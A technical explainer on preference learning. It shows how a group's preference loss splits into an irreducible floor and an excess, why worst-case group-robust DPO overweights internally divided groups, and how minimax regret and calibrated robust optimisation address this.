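# Telling internal disagreement from neglect when a group's preference loss is high

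## What a group's preference loss measures

Developers train language models partly on people's choices. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and the model learns to predict such choices or to write responses that people would choose. Preference loss is the average penalty a model receives for mispredicting which of two responses a person chose. Developers can compute it separately for each group of annotators, such as countries, age bands or company teams, and it can differ a good deal between groups.

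Group-robust training gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, because it minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm of this kind, which raises a group's weight as its cumulative loss grows. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods that train models on human preferences.) Extra weight makes sense if a high loss means that the model serves the group badly. But a group's loss is also high when its members disagree with each other, or when each of them answers inconsistently. In those cases extra weight may not help, because no model with the same information could have predicted the members' choices much better.

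### From comparisons to a loss

A record in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, the response the annotator chose, $y_w$, and the response the annotator rejected, $y_l$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the preference information in such records consists of one probability for each prompt and pair of responses, the chance that the first response beats the second. For a group, this is the soft label $\eta$, the probability that a person drawn from the group prefers the first response. Each recorded choice is one random outcome with that probability, like one toss of a biased coin.

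Most training methods predict choices with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a score $r(x,y)$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen, while a difference of 0.85 gives the higher-scored response about 70% and a difference of 2.2 gives it about 90%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. The log loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. With natural logarithms, a 50% prediction has a loss of 0.693 nats whichever response the person chooses.

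The scores need not come from a separate model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read them off the language model itself. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the same model before preference training. A response's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier $\pi$ is than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write it. Let $h$ be the gap between the chosen and the rejected response on that logarithmic scale:

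$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

The loss falls as training makes the chosen response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. When training starts from the reference model, $h$ is zero everywhere, so every group begins with a loss of 0.693. The groups' losses diverge as the model learns, but if a group's members split evenly on every pair, its loss cannot fall below 0.693.

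Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a weakness in DPO. If every recorded choice on a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the optimum lies at an infinite gap whatever the value of $\beta$. A few records are enough to produce this, even where the true share is only 80%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation or IPO, uses a squared penalty:

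$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The loss is lowest when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses equals a fixed target, and it rises when the gap is larger or smaller.

### The floor and the excess

Take one prompt and one pair of responses. A share $\eta$ of the group prefers the first response, and the model predicts a share $q$. The expected log loss is $-\eta \log q - (1-\eta)\log(1-q)$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate it into two terms on the way to another proof:

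$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{-\eta\log\eta - (1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)}_{\text{floor}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\log\frac{\eta}{q} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-q}}_{\text{excess}}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the group's choices. It does not contain $q$, so the model cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when $q$ equals $\eta$ and positive otherwise. The entropy is therefore the loss floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on the group given the model's inputs. The divergence is the excess loss, measured here against all possible models.

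Over many prompts, each term is the average of its values on the individual prompts. The floor is therefore the average of the entropies, not the entropy of the average share. A group that picks the first response 90% of the time on half its prompts and 10% of the time on the other half has an overall share of 50%, but its floor is low because its members mostly agree on each prompt.

Suppose two groups compare the same two responses to a prompt. In group A, 90% prefer the first response and the model predicts 70%. In group B, 55% prefer that response and the model predicts 55%.

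| Group | Share preferring the first response | Model's prediction | Loss (nats) | Floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |

B has the higher raw loss, so a group-robust method would give it more weight. But the model's prediction for B is already exact, so extra weight cannot lower its loss. Meanwhile, A loses weight even though its members mostly agree and the model understates their agreement by twenty points. A has the higher excess loss. Ramesh and colleagues describe groups as harder to learn when the competing responses are close in preference probability. That is a fair description of training on limited data, but such a group can, like B, have the highest raw loss even when the model already predicts its preferences exactly.

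Training also cannot usefully make the two losses equal. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a classifier's error within each group into noise (the error of the best possible predictor), bias (error from a model too rigid to fit the group) and variance (error due to the particular limited sample used for training). It proves that if the noise differs between groups, the best possible predictor cannot have equal error on both. Making the errors equal requires either new information or added bias or variance. In the example, B's loss cannot fall below 0.688, so the only way to close the gap is to make the predictions for A worse until its loss also reaches 0.688.

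The size of the excess depends on the choice of loss. If the loss counts wrong predictions instead of penalising misplaced confidence, the floor is the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is 10% for A and 45% for B. The model above favours the first response in both groups, so it meets both floors and A's excess is zero. Wills and colleagues prove that the shortfall in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess log loss, so a small excess log loss guarantees near-optimal accuracy. But a model with optimal accuracy for A can still badly misjudge how strongly A prefers the chosen response, and so have a large excess log loss.

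Switching from DPO to IPO does not remove the floor either. If the model can freely set the gap $h$ for a pair, here the first response's lead over the second, the squared loss has a floor of $\eta(1-\eta)/\beta^2$, reached at $h = (2\eta-1)/(2\beta)$. B's floor is then 2.75 times A's, compared with 2.1 times under log loss, so the divided group looks even worse by comparison on this pair.

Theoretical work on preference learning usually ignores the floor. Pukdee and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry loss as a constant plus a divergence term and study the divergence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the IPO loss on sampled choices equals its idealised version up to an additive constant that does not depend on the model. Ignoring the constant does no harm for one model and one dataset, because it does not change where the minimum is. But each group has its own constant, so a ranking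 of groups by raw loss reflects differences in the constants as well as in the model's errors.

### Where the floor comes from

B's floor of 0.688 gives no hint of why its members' choices vary. To look inside it, let $\eta_i$ be the probability that member $i$ picks the first response on any one occasion. The group's share $\eta$ is the average of these, and the entropy $H$ splits again:

$$H(\eta) = \underbrace{\text{average of } H(\eta_i)}_{\text{within-person noise}} + \underbrace{H(\eta) - \text{average of } H(\eta_i)}_{\text{persistent disagreement}}.$$

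Within-person noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question on different occasions. Persistent disagreement is differences between members that would remain if they answered again. Suppose half of B's members pick the first response 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The group's share is still 55% and its floor 0.688, of which 0.413 is noise and 0.275 is persistent disagreement. Other mixtures with the same average, including all noise or all disagreement, would give the same group loss.

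The same split works with variances instead of entropies, and the literature uses both. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, define persistent disagreement as the variance between people's stable tendencies, and stress that this differs from the variance of the labels. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides the variance of a numerical rating into three parts: noise within each annotator, differences between annotators, and uncertainty about the annotators' average. Only the third part shrinks as more labels are collected, so Lail combines the first two. This is reasonable for deciding where to buy more labels, which is Lail's purpose, but less so for deciding what to do about a group with a high loss.

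A high loss can have three causes. The first is neglect, or high excess loss, where the model could serve the group better than it does. Giving the group more weight or collecting more data from it may help. The second is persistent disagreement between members, which requires a model that can tell them apart and answer them differently. The third is within-person noise, where the same person would choose differently next week. Telling members apart doesn't help here, but clearer questions or more careful annotation might. Real groups will usually show a mixture. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fitted statistical models to a dataset in which annotators judged how one sentence bears on another. It found that stable annotator tendencies played a large part in the disagreement, alongside ambiguous items and a smaller variation from one judgement to the next. Those are not preference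 data, but there is little reason to expect disagreement over chatbot responses to have simpler causes.

The standard formulas don't specify what causes the loss floor, and papers make different assumptions about it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over the humans one might ask, each of whom either prefers the first response or does not. Under that definition, the whole floor is persistent disagreement. Ramesh and colleagues assume one underlying reward function per group and apply the Bradley–Terry model to it, so variation within a group looks like noise around a shared preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for both disagreement between annotators and human irrationality. All three approaches can start from the same kind of record, a prompt with a winning and a losing response.

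### Irreducible relative to what

The floor on a group's preference loss depends on the information the model is given about the prompt and the person. Writers on uncertainty often call this floor "aleatoric" or "irreducible", terms that wrongly suggest it is a fixed property of the people.

The two-group example used a group-conditioned model, one whose input includes the user's group. Otherwise it could not have predicted 70% for A and 55% for B on the same prompt. Ramesh and colleagues provide this input by adding the group's name or index to the prompt. Without that label, if the groups are of equal size, the best single prediction is 72.5% and the lowest achievable average loss is 0.588 nats. The label lowers that loss to 0.507. The difference of 0.08 nats comes from disagreement between the groups, and it is irreducible for a model without the label. Information about individuals can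 reduce the loss further. In the version of B where half the members lean 90% and half lean 20%, a model whose input also included each person's half could reduce B's loss from 0.688 to 0.413.

Such knowledge could come from a person's earlier choices, provided the method tracks who made them. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that a person's hidden context carries over from one annotation to the next, and that methods which average over people for each response lose the connection between one person's annotations. These methods can represent how divided a group is, but they can't use a person's earlier choices to predict later ones.

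More information never raises the floor on average. *A-IPO* (2025), which trains on preferences with an inferred intent added to the prompt, states this for any loss function. But uncertainty can rise for a particular subgroup. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property whose other features make a sale almost impossible, until one learns that it is a Park Avenue penthouse and the odds move towards even. Similarly, without the group label, the best prediction for everyone is 72.5%, with an entropy of 0.588, while with the label, the prediction for B has an entropy of 0.688. B's loss still falls, from 0.758 to 0.688, because the shared prediction was overconfident about B.

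The floor also depends on which models one allows. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that treats any error left by the best model in a chosen class as irreducible, and another that counts only error no possible model could remove. The choice matters for preference data because the Bradley–Terry model is itself a restriction. Wills and colleagues show that for any three responses A, B and C, it forces the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that one response beats another) of A over B, B over C and C over A to sum to zero. Real preferences need not satisfy this constraint. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the resulting excess loss stays above a fixed positive amount however large the network grows.

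A group of three people is enough to produce the problem. Suppose one ranks three responses *a*, *b*, *c*, another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the last ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds of the group prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. If the three pairs come up equally often, a score-based model does best by predicting 50% for every pair, which gives a loss of 0.693. A model that can treat each pair separately could reach 0.637. The group therefore has an excess loss of 0.057 relative to the best possible model and might look neglected, but its excess relative to the best score-based model is zero, and giving it more weight in DPO training would change nothing.

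## Why worst-case loss favours the noisiest group

Group-robust methods set their weights from raw loss, which includes each group's floor. Ramesh and colleagues look for the model $\pi$ that makes the largest group loss as small as possible. They call their method GRPO, but that abbreviation usually means group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a "group" is a batch of responses to one prompt. The names of the method's two versions, GR-DPO and GR-IPO, avoid the confusion. With DPO's log loss, the objective is

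$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds group $g$'s records and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because a weighted average of losses is largest when all the weight sits on the group with the highest loss. The second form leads to an algorithm that alternates between raising the weights of high-loss groups and training the model on the reweighted data.

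### How the weight moves

GR-DPO repeats four steps, where $N$ is the number of records in the dataset and $N_g$ the number from group $g$:

1. Draw one record at random from the whole dataset and note its group $g$.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the record, and multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
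4. Take a gradient step on the record, scaled by the new $\alpha_g$ and by $N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being sampled less often, so on average each update multiplies a group's weight by an amount that depends only on the group's average loss. The ratio between two groups' weights grows exponentially with the difference between their cumulative losses. In Ramesh and colleagues' variant of GR-IPO for linear models, each round updates every group's weight at once and then solves exactly for the best model.

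In group A from before, 90% prefer the first response and the model predicts 70%, for a loss of 0.441. In group B, 55% prefer it and the model predicts 55%, for a loss of 0.688. If the groups start with equal weights, the losses stay constant, and the step size is 0.1, then after 100 updates B's weight is $e^{0.1 \times 100 \times 0.247} \approx 11.8$ times A's. B then holds about 92% of the total weight, and over 99% after 200 updates.

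This weight does not help B. The gradient on a single record pushes the model towards the chosen response, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected one. For B, 55% of records push up with a force of 0.45 and 45% push down with a force of 0.55, so the pushes cancel. For A, they leave a net upward push of 0.20. Weight on B therefore amplifies random fluctuations, while A, which could still improve, receives less and less weight.

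If the losses stay fixed, A's weights over all future updates add up to only about 28, no matter how long training continues. Equal weighting would give A that much in 56 updates. If A's loss falls, the gap to B widens and A's weight shrinks even faster.

A smaller step size only delays the shift. Ramesh and colleagues used 0.5 for GR-DPO on synthetic data, which would bring B to 92% after 20 updates. They used 0.0000005 when they trained a language model with GR-IPO, but they also set $\beta$ to 0.01, which puts the IPO loss in the hundreds or thousands. At their floors, A and B would have IPO losses of 900 and 2,475, and B would reach 92% after about 3,100 updates.

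### What a binding floor leaves undecided

Ramesh and colleagues prove that averaging the model's parameters over $T$ updates gives a worst-case loss within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best possible. The proof needs a convex, bounded loss and bounded parameters. These conditions can hold when developers train only a language model's final layer, but not in general when they train the whole network.

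The guarantee covers only the worst-case loss, which in the example cannot fall below B's floor of 0.688. Once the prediction for B is exact, the model is optimal as long as its loss on A is at most 0.688, which is true of any prediction for A from about 50.3% to 99.9%. Nine in ten of A's members agree, yet under this objective a model that treats them as almost evenly split is as good as one that predicts 90%.

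A group-conditioned model with enough capacity can avoid this harm because it can answer each group separately, so learning about A doesn't worsen its predictions for B. The perfect model is then one of the optimal models, but the objective doesn't favour it over the others. The result therefore depends on how much the predictions for A improved before A's weight became negligible.

Two simple methods can break the tie. Ramesh and colleagues suggest mixing the worst-case loss with an ordinary average, using a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1. Group $g$'s effective weight becomes $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, where $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight. With two equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.8$, A always keeps at least 10% of the weight, which is enough for a flexible model's prediction for A to reach 90% eventually. They propose the mixture to protect average performance and leave the choice of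 $\chi$ open. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) instead picks the model with the lowest worst-group loss among Pareto-optimal models, those that cannot improve for one group without getting worse for another. This rules out predicting 50.3% for A, since moving to 90% helps A without hurting B.

Neither remedy helps as much when the groups compete. In the extreme case, the model must give both groups the same prediction because it doesn't know the user's group or lacks the capacity to use that information. The table compares three objectives for groups of equal size. Excess here is relative to the best prediction for the group alone, which is the same whether we minimise that group's loss over all models or only over those that give both groups the same prediction.

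| Objective | Shared prediction | A's loss | B's loss | A's excess | B's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case loss | 55% | 0.618 | 0.688 | 0.293 | 0 |
| Lowest average loss | 72.5% | 0.419 | 0.758 | 0.093 | 0.070 |
| Lowest worst-case excess | 73.8% | 0.407 | 0.770 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

Minimising the worst-case loss gives the prediction that would be best if B were the only group. Requiring Pareto optimality changes nothing, because any move away from 55% makes B slightly worse off. Choosing the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest gap between the groups' losses, the criterion in *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019), also gives 55%. Dropping the Pareto requirement and making the losses equal would be worse still, because the shared prediction would be 50% and both groups would have a loss of 0.693.

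Real language models lie between these cases. Even when the prompt names the group, the same parameters produce everyone's answers, so training on one group affects the others. The harm depends on how strongly the groups compete for those parameters, which the objective alone does not determine.

A small experiment shows the mechanism in ordinary classification. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The correct rule was the same for all three, but they flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the general method that GR-DPO adapts to preferences. The noisy group's loss stayed above the others, so group DRO trained on that group alone. On test data with correct labels, the worst group's loss was 0.35 under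 group DRO and 0.25 under their own method, which favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups. The learned parameters also varied more between runs under group DRO, with a variance of 1.88 against 0.32.

The noisy group's data still reflected the right rule here, so the damage came from learning that rule from worse data. Groups whose preferences conflict could fare worse. Piratla and colleagues note that the result also depends on the model being too simple to memorise the flipped labels. A large network trained for long enough could drive its training loss on the noisy group towards zero, and the group weights would then no longer reflect the floor. Its loss on new data from a group with real disagreement would still be high. Piratla and colleagues did, however, find the same pattern with a deeper network on images of handwritten digits.

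### Subtracting each group's best loss

Minimax regret optimisation removes the floor before comparing groups. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define a model's regret on a group as its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ reaches on that group. They then minimise the largest regret:

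$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \max_{g}\ \Big[R_g(f) - \min_{f'\in\mathcal{F}} R_g(f')\Big],$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ on group $g$. This is excess loss with the minimum taken over one model class.

Their first example has two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of both means, under squared loss.

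| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, coin | Regret, constant source | Regret, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Because of its noise, the coin has a loss of at least 0.25 whatever the estimate. Its loss is the higher one in both rows, so it alone determines the worst-case loss, which is 0.29 for an estimate of 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6. Minimising worst-case loss therefore selects 0.6, which is slightly better for the coin but far too high for the constant source. Minimax regret selects 0.3, because the largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6. This result does not depend on the very small model class, since the largest excess loss measured against the true means would be 0.04 for 0.3 and 0.25 for 0.6.

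Agarwal and Zhang give an example where choosing a model by raw loss is arguably better than choosing by regret. The example has two groups and three models. One of the losses includes an arbitrarily small extra amount, set to 0.01 here.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
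| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Minimising the worst-case loss selects $f_3$, whereas minimax regret selects $f_2$, which lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 and raises group 2's by 0.5. This happens because group 1's regret is measured against $f_1$, which is perfect for group 1 and useless for group 2. No acceptable compromise comes near $f_1$'s loss on group 1, so group 1's regret decides the outcome. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this may happen in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, possibly through overfitting. That is a serious concern for preference data, because a model fitted to a small group's few records can reach a very low loss by memorising them, which would make the group look neglected.

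Minimax regret corrects for differences in noise but can still serve a group badly if it has little to gain. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Compared with predicting an average income for everyone, the best model could reduce the loss about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but for white workers it raised the loss above that of the simple average by 74% of their possible improvement. Both groups fall short of their best possible loss by about the same absolute amount, because 18% of the non-white workers' possible improvement is close to 174% of the white workers'. Han and colleagues propose comparing fractions of the possible improvement instead.

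### What the regret guarantee assumes

Minimising regret on a sample need not give low regret in the population, because the sample also determines each group's baseline. Agarwal and Zhang bound the error this introduces. They state the result for test distributions that reweight the training data. When the distributions are groups and the records are independent draws, it comes to the following. With high probability, for every group $g$ at once,

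$$\text{Regret}_g(\hat f) \;\le\; \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\max_{g'}\text{Regret}_{g'}(f) \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_{\min}}} + \frac{d}{n_{\min}}\right).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model that minimises the worst-case regret on the sample, $n_{\min}$ is the expected number of records from the smallest group, and $d$ measures the complexity of the model class, with an allowance for the number of groups and the required confidence. The first term on the right is the regret due to compromise between groups. It is zero if one model is the best in the class for every group, as a sufficiently flexible group-conditioned model can be. The second term is sampling error, which the smallest group determines for all groups. Agarwal and Zhang also analyse a version that divides each group's regret by a measure of its sampling error, which gives large groups tighter guarantees when one model suits all groups.

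The regret bound assumes a finite number of groups and a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the prediction. DPO's log loss has no upper limit, so the bound applies only if something restricts how confident the model can become. For a large language model, the complexity term can also be so large that the bound is uninformative in practice. The bound is still useful for comparison with the corresponding bound for worst-case loss, which guarantees each group only a loss near the best achievable worst-case loss. In the running example, the worst-case bound would guarantee A a loss of about 0.688, however much A's members agree, while the regret bound would guarantee A a loss near its own floor of 0.325 if the model can treat the groups separately.

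Regret also has a statistical benefit. For squared loss and a convex class of models (one that contains every average of its members), the sampling error in regret can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ in a sample of $n$ records. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case under the same conditions where the error in worst-case loss shrinks no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error in regret can shrink faster because regret compares two models on the same noisy records, so much of the noise cancels.

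Minimax regret changes the weight update only slightly. GR-DPO multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of its loss, while minimax regret uses the exponential of its excess loss, which is its loss minus its baseline. With the same starting losses and step size as before, and the floors as baselines, A would hold about 76% of the weight after 100 updates instead of 8%. The weights would stop changing once A's excess loss reached zero.

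Computation is the harder part. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first fits a separate best model for each group, then refits the shared model from scratch in every round. Making the optimisation error as small as the sampling error takes on the order of n² rounds, where n is the sample size, which is infeasible for a language model. Zhang, Bai and Tu (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace the refitting with small stochastic steps that also estimate each group's minimum loss. Errors in those estimates bias the gradients, but Zhang, Bai and Tu prove that the bias stays under control. Their theory relies on convex optimisation, so it does not extend to training a whole network.

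### Noise, bias and variance

Regret relative to a model class can miss a group that every model in the class fits badly. The group's baseline is then high and its regret can be zero, as with the group of three people whose preferences form a cycle. The decomposition by Chen and colleagues separates this kind of failure, which counts as bias, from noise, the error of the best possible predictor. They define bias and variance using the models an algorithm would learn from many different training sets. Bias is the loss of the typical prediction across those sets relative to the best predictor, and variance is the loss from individual models differing from the typical prediction.

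For two groups, the gap in error is then

$$\big|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\big|,$$

where $N$, $B$ and $V$ are the groups' average noise, bias and variance. This is exact for squared error. It also holds when the error counts wrong predictions, but with adjusted terms: where the typical prediction is wrong, variance reduces the error, because a model that strays from it is right. The theorem does not cover log loss, so it applies to preference accuracy and to squared losses such as IPO's but not directly to DPO's.

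When the difference between groups is in variance, the remedy is more data from the group with the higher variance. When it is in bias, the remedy is a more flexible model. When it is in noise, Chen and colleagues recommend measuring more variables. In preference data, those would be facts about the prompt or the person, which can help with persistent disagreement but not with within-person noise.

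Chen and colleagues choose which variables to collect by looking for subpopulations where the gap in error rates between groups is unusually wide. Using census data on 32,561 people, they trained a model to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Among managers and executives who earned that much, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. They suggest that the available variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help.

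Learning curves help to tell the parts apart. Chen and colleagues trained models on random subsets of different sizes, averaged over 50 trials, and fitted each group's error with

$$\text{error}_g(n) = a_g\,n^{-b_g} + c_g,$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks as data accumulate and mostly reflects variance. The constant $c_g$ is what would remain with unlimited data: the noise, plus any bias that more data cannot cure. If B's curve is flat at 0.688 while A's is still falling, more data would help A and not B, even though B has the higher loss at every sample size.

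Their three datasets gave three different answers:

- **Income.** Between 1,000 and 10,000 training examples, the gap between men and women in missed high earners fell by 40%. The fitted curves implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data, along with one of about 8 points in false alarms. A separate nearest-neighbour method put the lowest achievable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, so part of the difference is probably noise.
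- **Deaths in intensive care.** Error fell with more data for all five ethnic groups. Among cancer patients, though, it ranged from 12% to 30% between groups, and extra data did not seem to help. The researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.
- **Book ratings.** The mean squared error in predicting ratings from review text was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Only 18% of the reviews concerned books by women. When the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

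The book ratings are the clearest example of neglect, because adding data closed the gap directly. The fitted constants, 0.0011 for men and 0.0013 for women, are less convincing, because they would mean that with enough reviews a model could predict a reader's rating from the text almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues warn that the constant is hard to estimate because the shrinking term dominates at practical sample sizes, and their synthetic test illustrates the difficulty. A curve is therefore more reliable for showing that a group still benefits from data than for estimating where the benefit will end.

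Even a well-estimated constant mixes noise with bias, and one way to separate them is to compare models. Noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels when two models are compared on the same group. After allowing for variance, any remaining difference in error is a difference in bias. If a more flexible model lowers the constant, some of it was bias. If several kinds of model level off at the same point, noise is the more likely explanation, though a better model could still lower the constant.

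### Regret over uncertain rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use regret for a different purpose, to guard against errors in the reward model. Developers often train a reward model on human choices and then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is only an estimate, and if training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. To guard against this, they consider every reward function close to the learned one and choose the response probabilities that minimise the worst-case regret, measured against the best policy for the same reward function. In the version they implement, the rewards for a prompt's possible responses may differ from the learned rewards by a total of $\delta$. ("Wasserstein" refers to the distance they use between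 distributions of rewards.)

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with learned rewards of 1 and 0.8, and $\delta$ is 1. Maximising the worst-case reward gives each response a probability of 50%, which ignores the learned ranking. Minimising the worst-case regret gives the first response 60% and the second 40%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards rank the responses correctly, minimising worst-case regret achieves at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case reward.

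The experiments used a language model with half a billion parameters and a separate reward model as the judge. The best average improvement was 1.43 with regret, compared with 0.79 with worst-case reward and 1.27 with ordinary group relative policy optimisation. A simpler regret method reached 1.17, so the gain over ordinary training also depended on a smoother estimate of the worst case and on letting $\delta$ grow as the model changed.

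The worst case here is taken over errors in the reward model, not over groups of people. Wang and colleagues let each user have a different reward function, but their objective depends only on the average. A response that everyone agrees on therefore scores the same as one that sharply divides the population, if the average rewards match.

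## Choosing the baseline to subtract from each group's loss

Minimax regret subtracts each group's lowest achievable loss, but developers seldom know that number. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, study a more general objective that leaves the choice of baseline open:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{g}\ \big[L_g(w) - r_g\big].$$

Here $L_g(w)$ is the expected loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $w$, and $r_g$ is the group's calibration constant, the amount subtracted from its loss before groups are compared. This method is called calibrated distributionally robust optimisation, or calibrated DRO. If every constant is zero, the objective is ordinary worst-case loss. If each constant is the group's lowest achievable loss, the objective is minimax regret. Only the differences between constants matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the ranking of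 groups unchanged.

### Every weighting implies a set of constants

Słowik and Bottou prove two results that connect calibration constants with the weights groups receive in training. Theorem 1 starts with given constants and a finite number of groups with differentiable losses. It shows that at any local minimum of the calibrated objective, some weighted average of the group losses has zero gradient. Otherwise, some small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss at once. That change would also lower the largest calibrated loss, so the model could not have been at a local minimum.

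Theorem 3 shows that a model at a local minimum of any weighted average of the group losses is also at a local minimum of the calibrated objective if each group's constant is set to the model's loss on that group. The model's calibrated losses are then all zero, so lowering the largest one would mean lowering every group's loss. No nearby model can do this, because it would also lower the weighted average.

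Ordinary training minimises a weighted average of the groups' losses, with each group weighted by its share of the data. A developer who pools all the records and uses no robust method therefore still accepts particular gaps between groups. These gaps can be large, as in the running example, where 90% of group A and 55% of group B prefer the first response and the model must give both groups the same prediction.

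| A's share of the data | Shared prediction | A's loss | B's loss | Gap accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.0% | 0.527 | 0.698 | 0.171 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.419 | 0.758 | 0.339 |
| 80% | 83.0% | 0.345 | 0.900 | 0.555 |

The groups' floors differ by 0.363 nats. A would need about 54% of the weight to reproduce that gap. Giving A 80% of the weight because it supplied 80% of the records allows a much larger gap, and A may have supplied that many only because its annotators were easier to recruit.

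These constants describe the outcome of training but don't justify it, and developers can read them off only after the model is trained. Słowik and Bottou argue that somebody has to decide which gaps are acceptable, and that constants make this decision easier to discuss than weights do. Developers can compare a constant with a measured loss, but a weight of 54% means little by itself. The choice matters less for a flexible group-conditioned model, because any positive weights eventually lead it to the same two floors.

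For convex losses, the correspondence between weights and constants is exact, and raising a group's weight is equivalent to lowering its constant. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so Theorem 1 guarantees only that the weighted average has zero gradient at the best worst-case solution. Słowik and Bottou construct two loss curves for which this solution is a local maximum of the weighted average, so ordinary training on that average would move away from it. They expect this to be rare in large networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be nearly flat in most directions, but they do not prove it.

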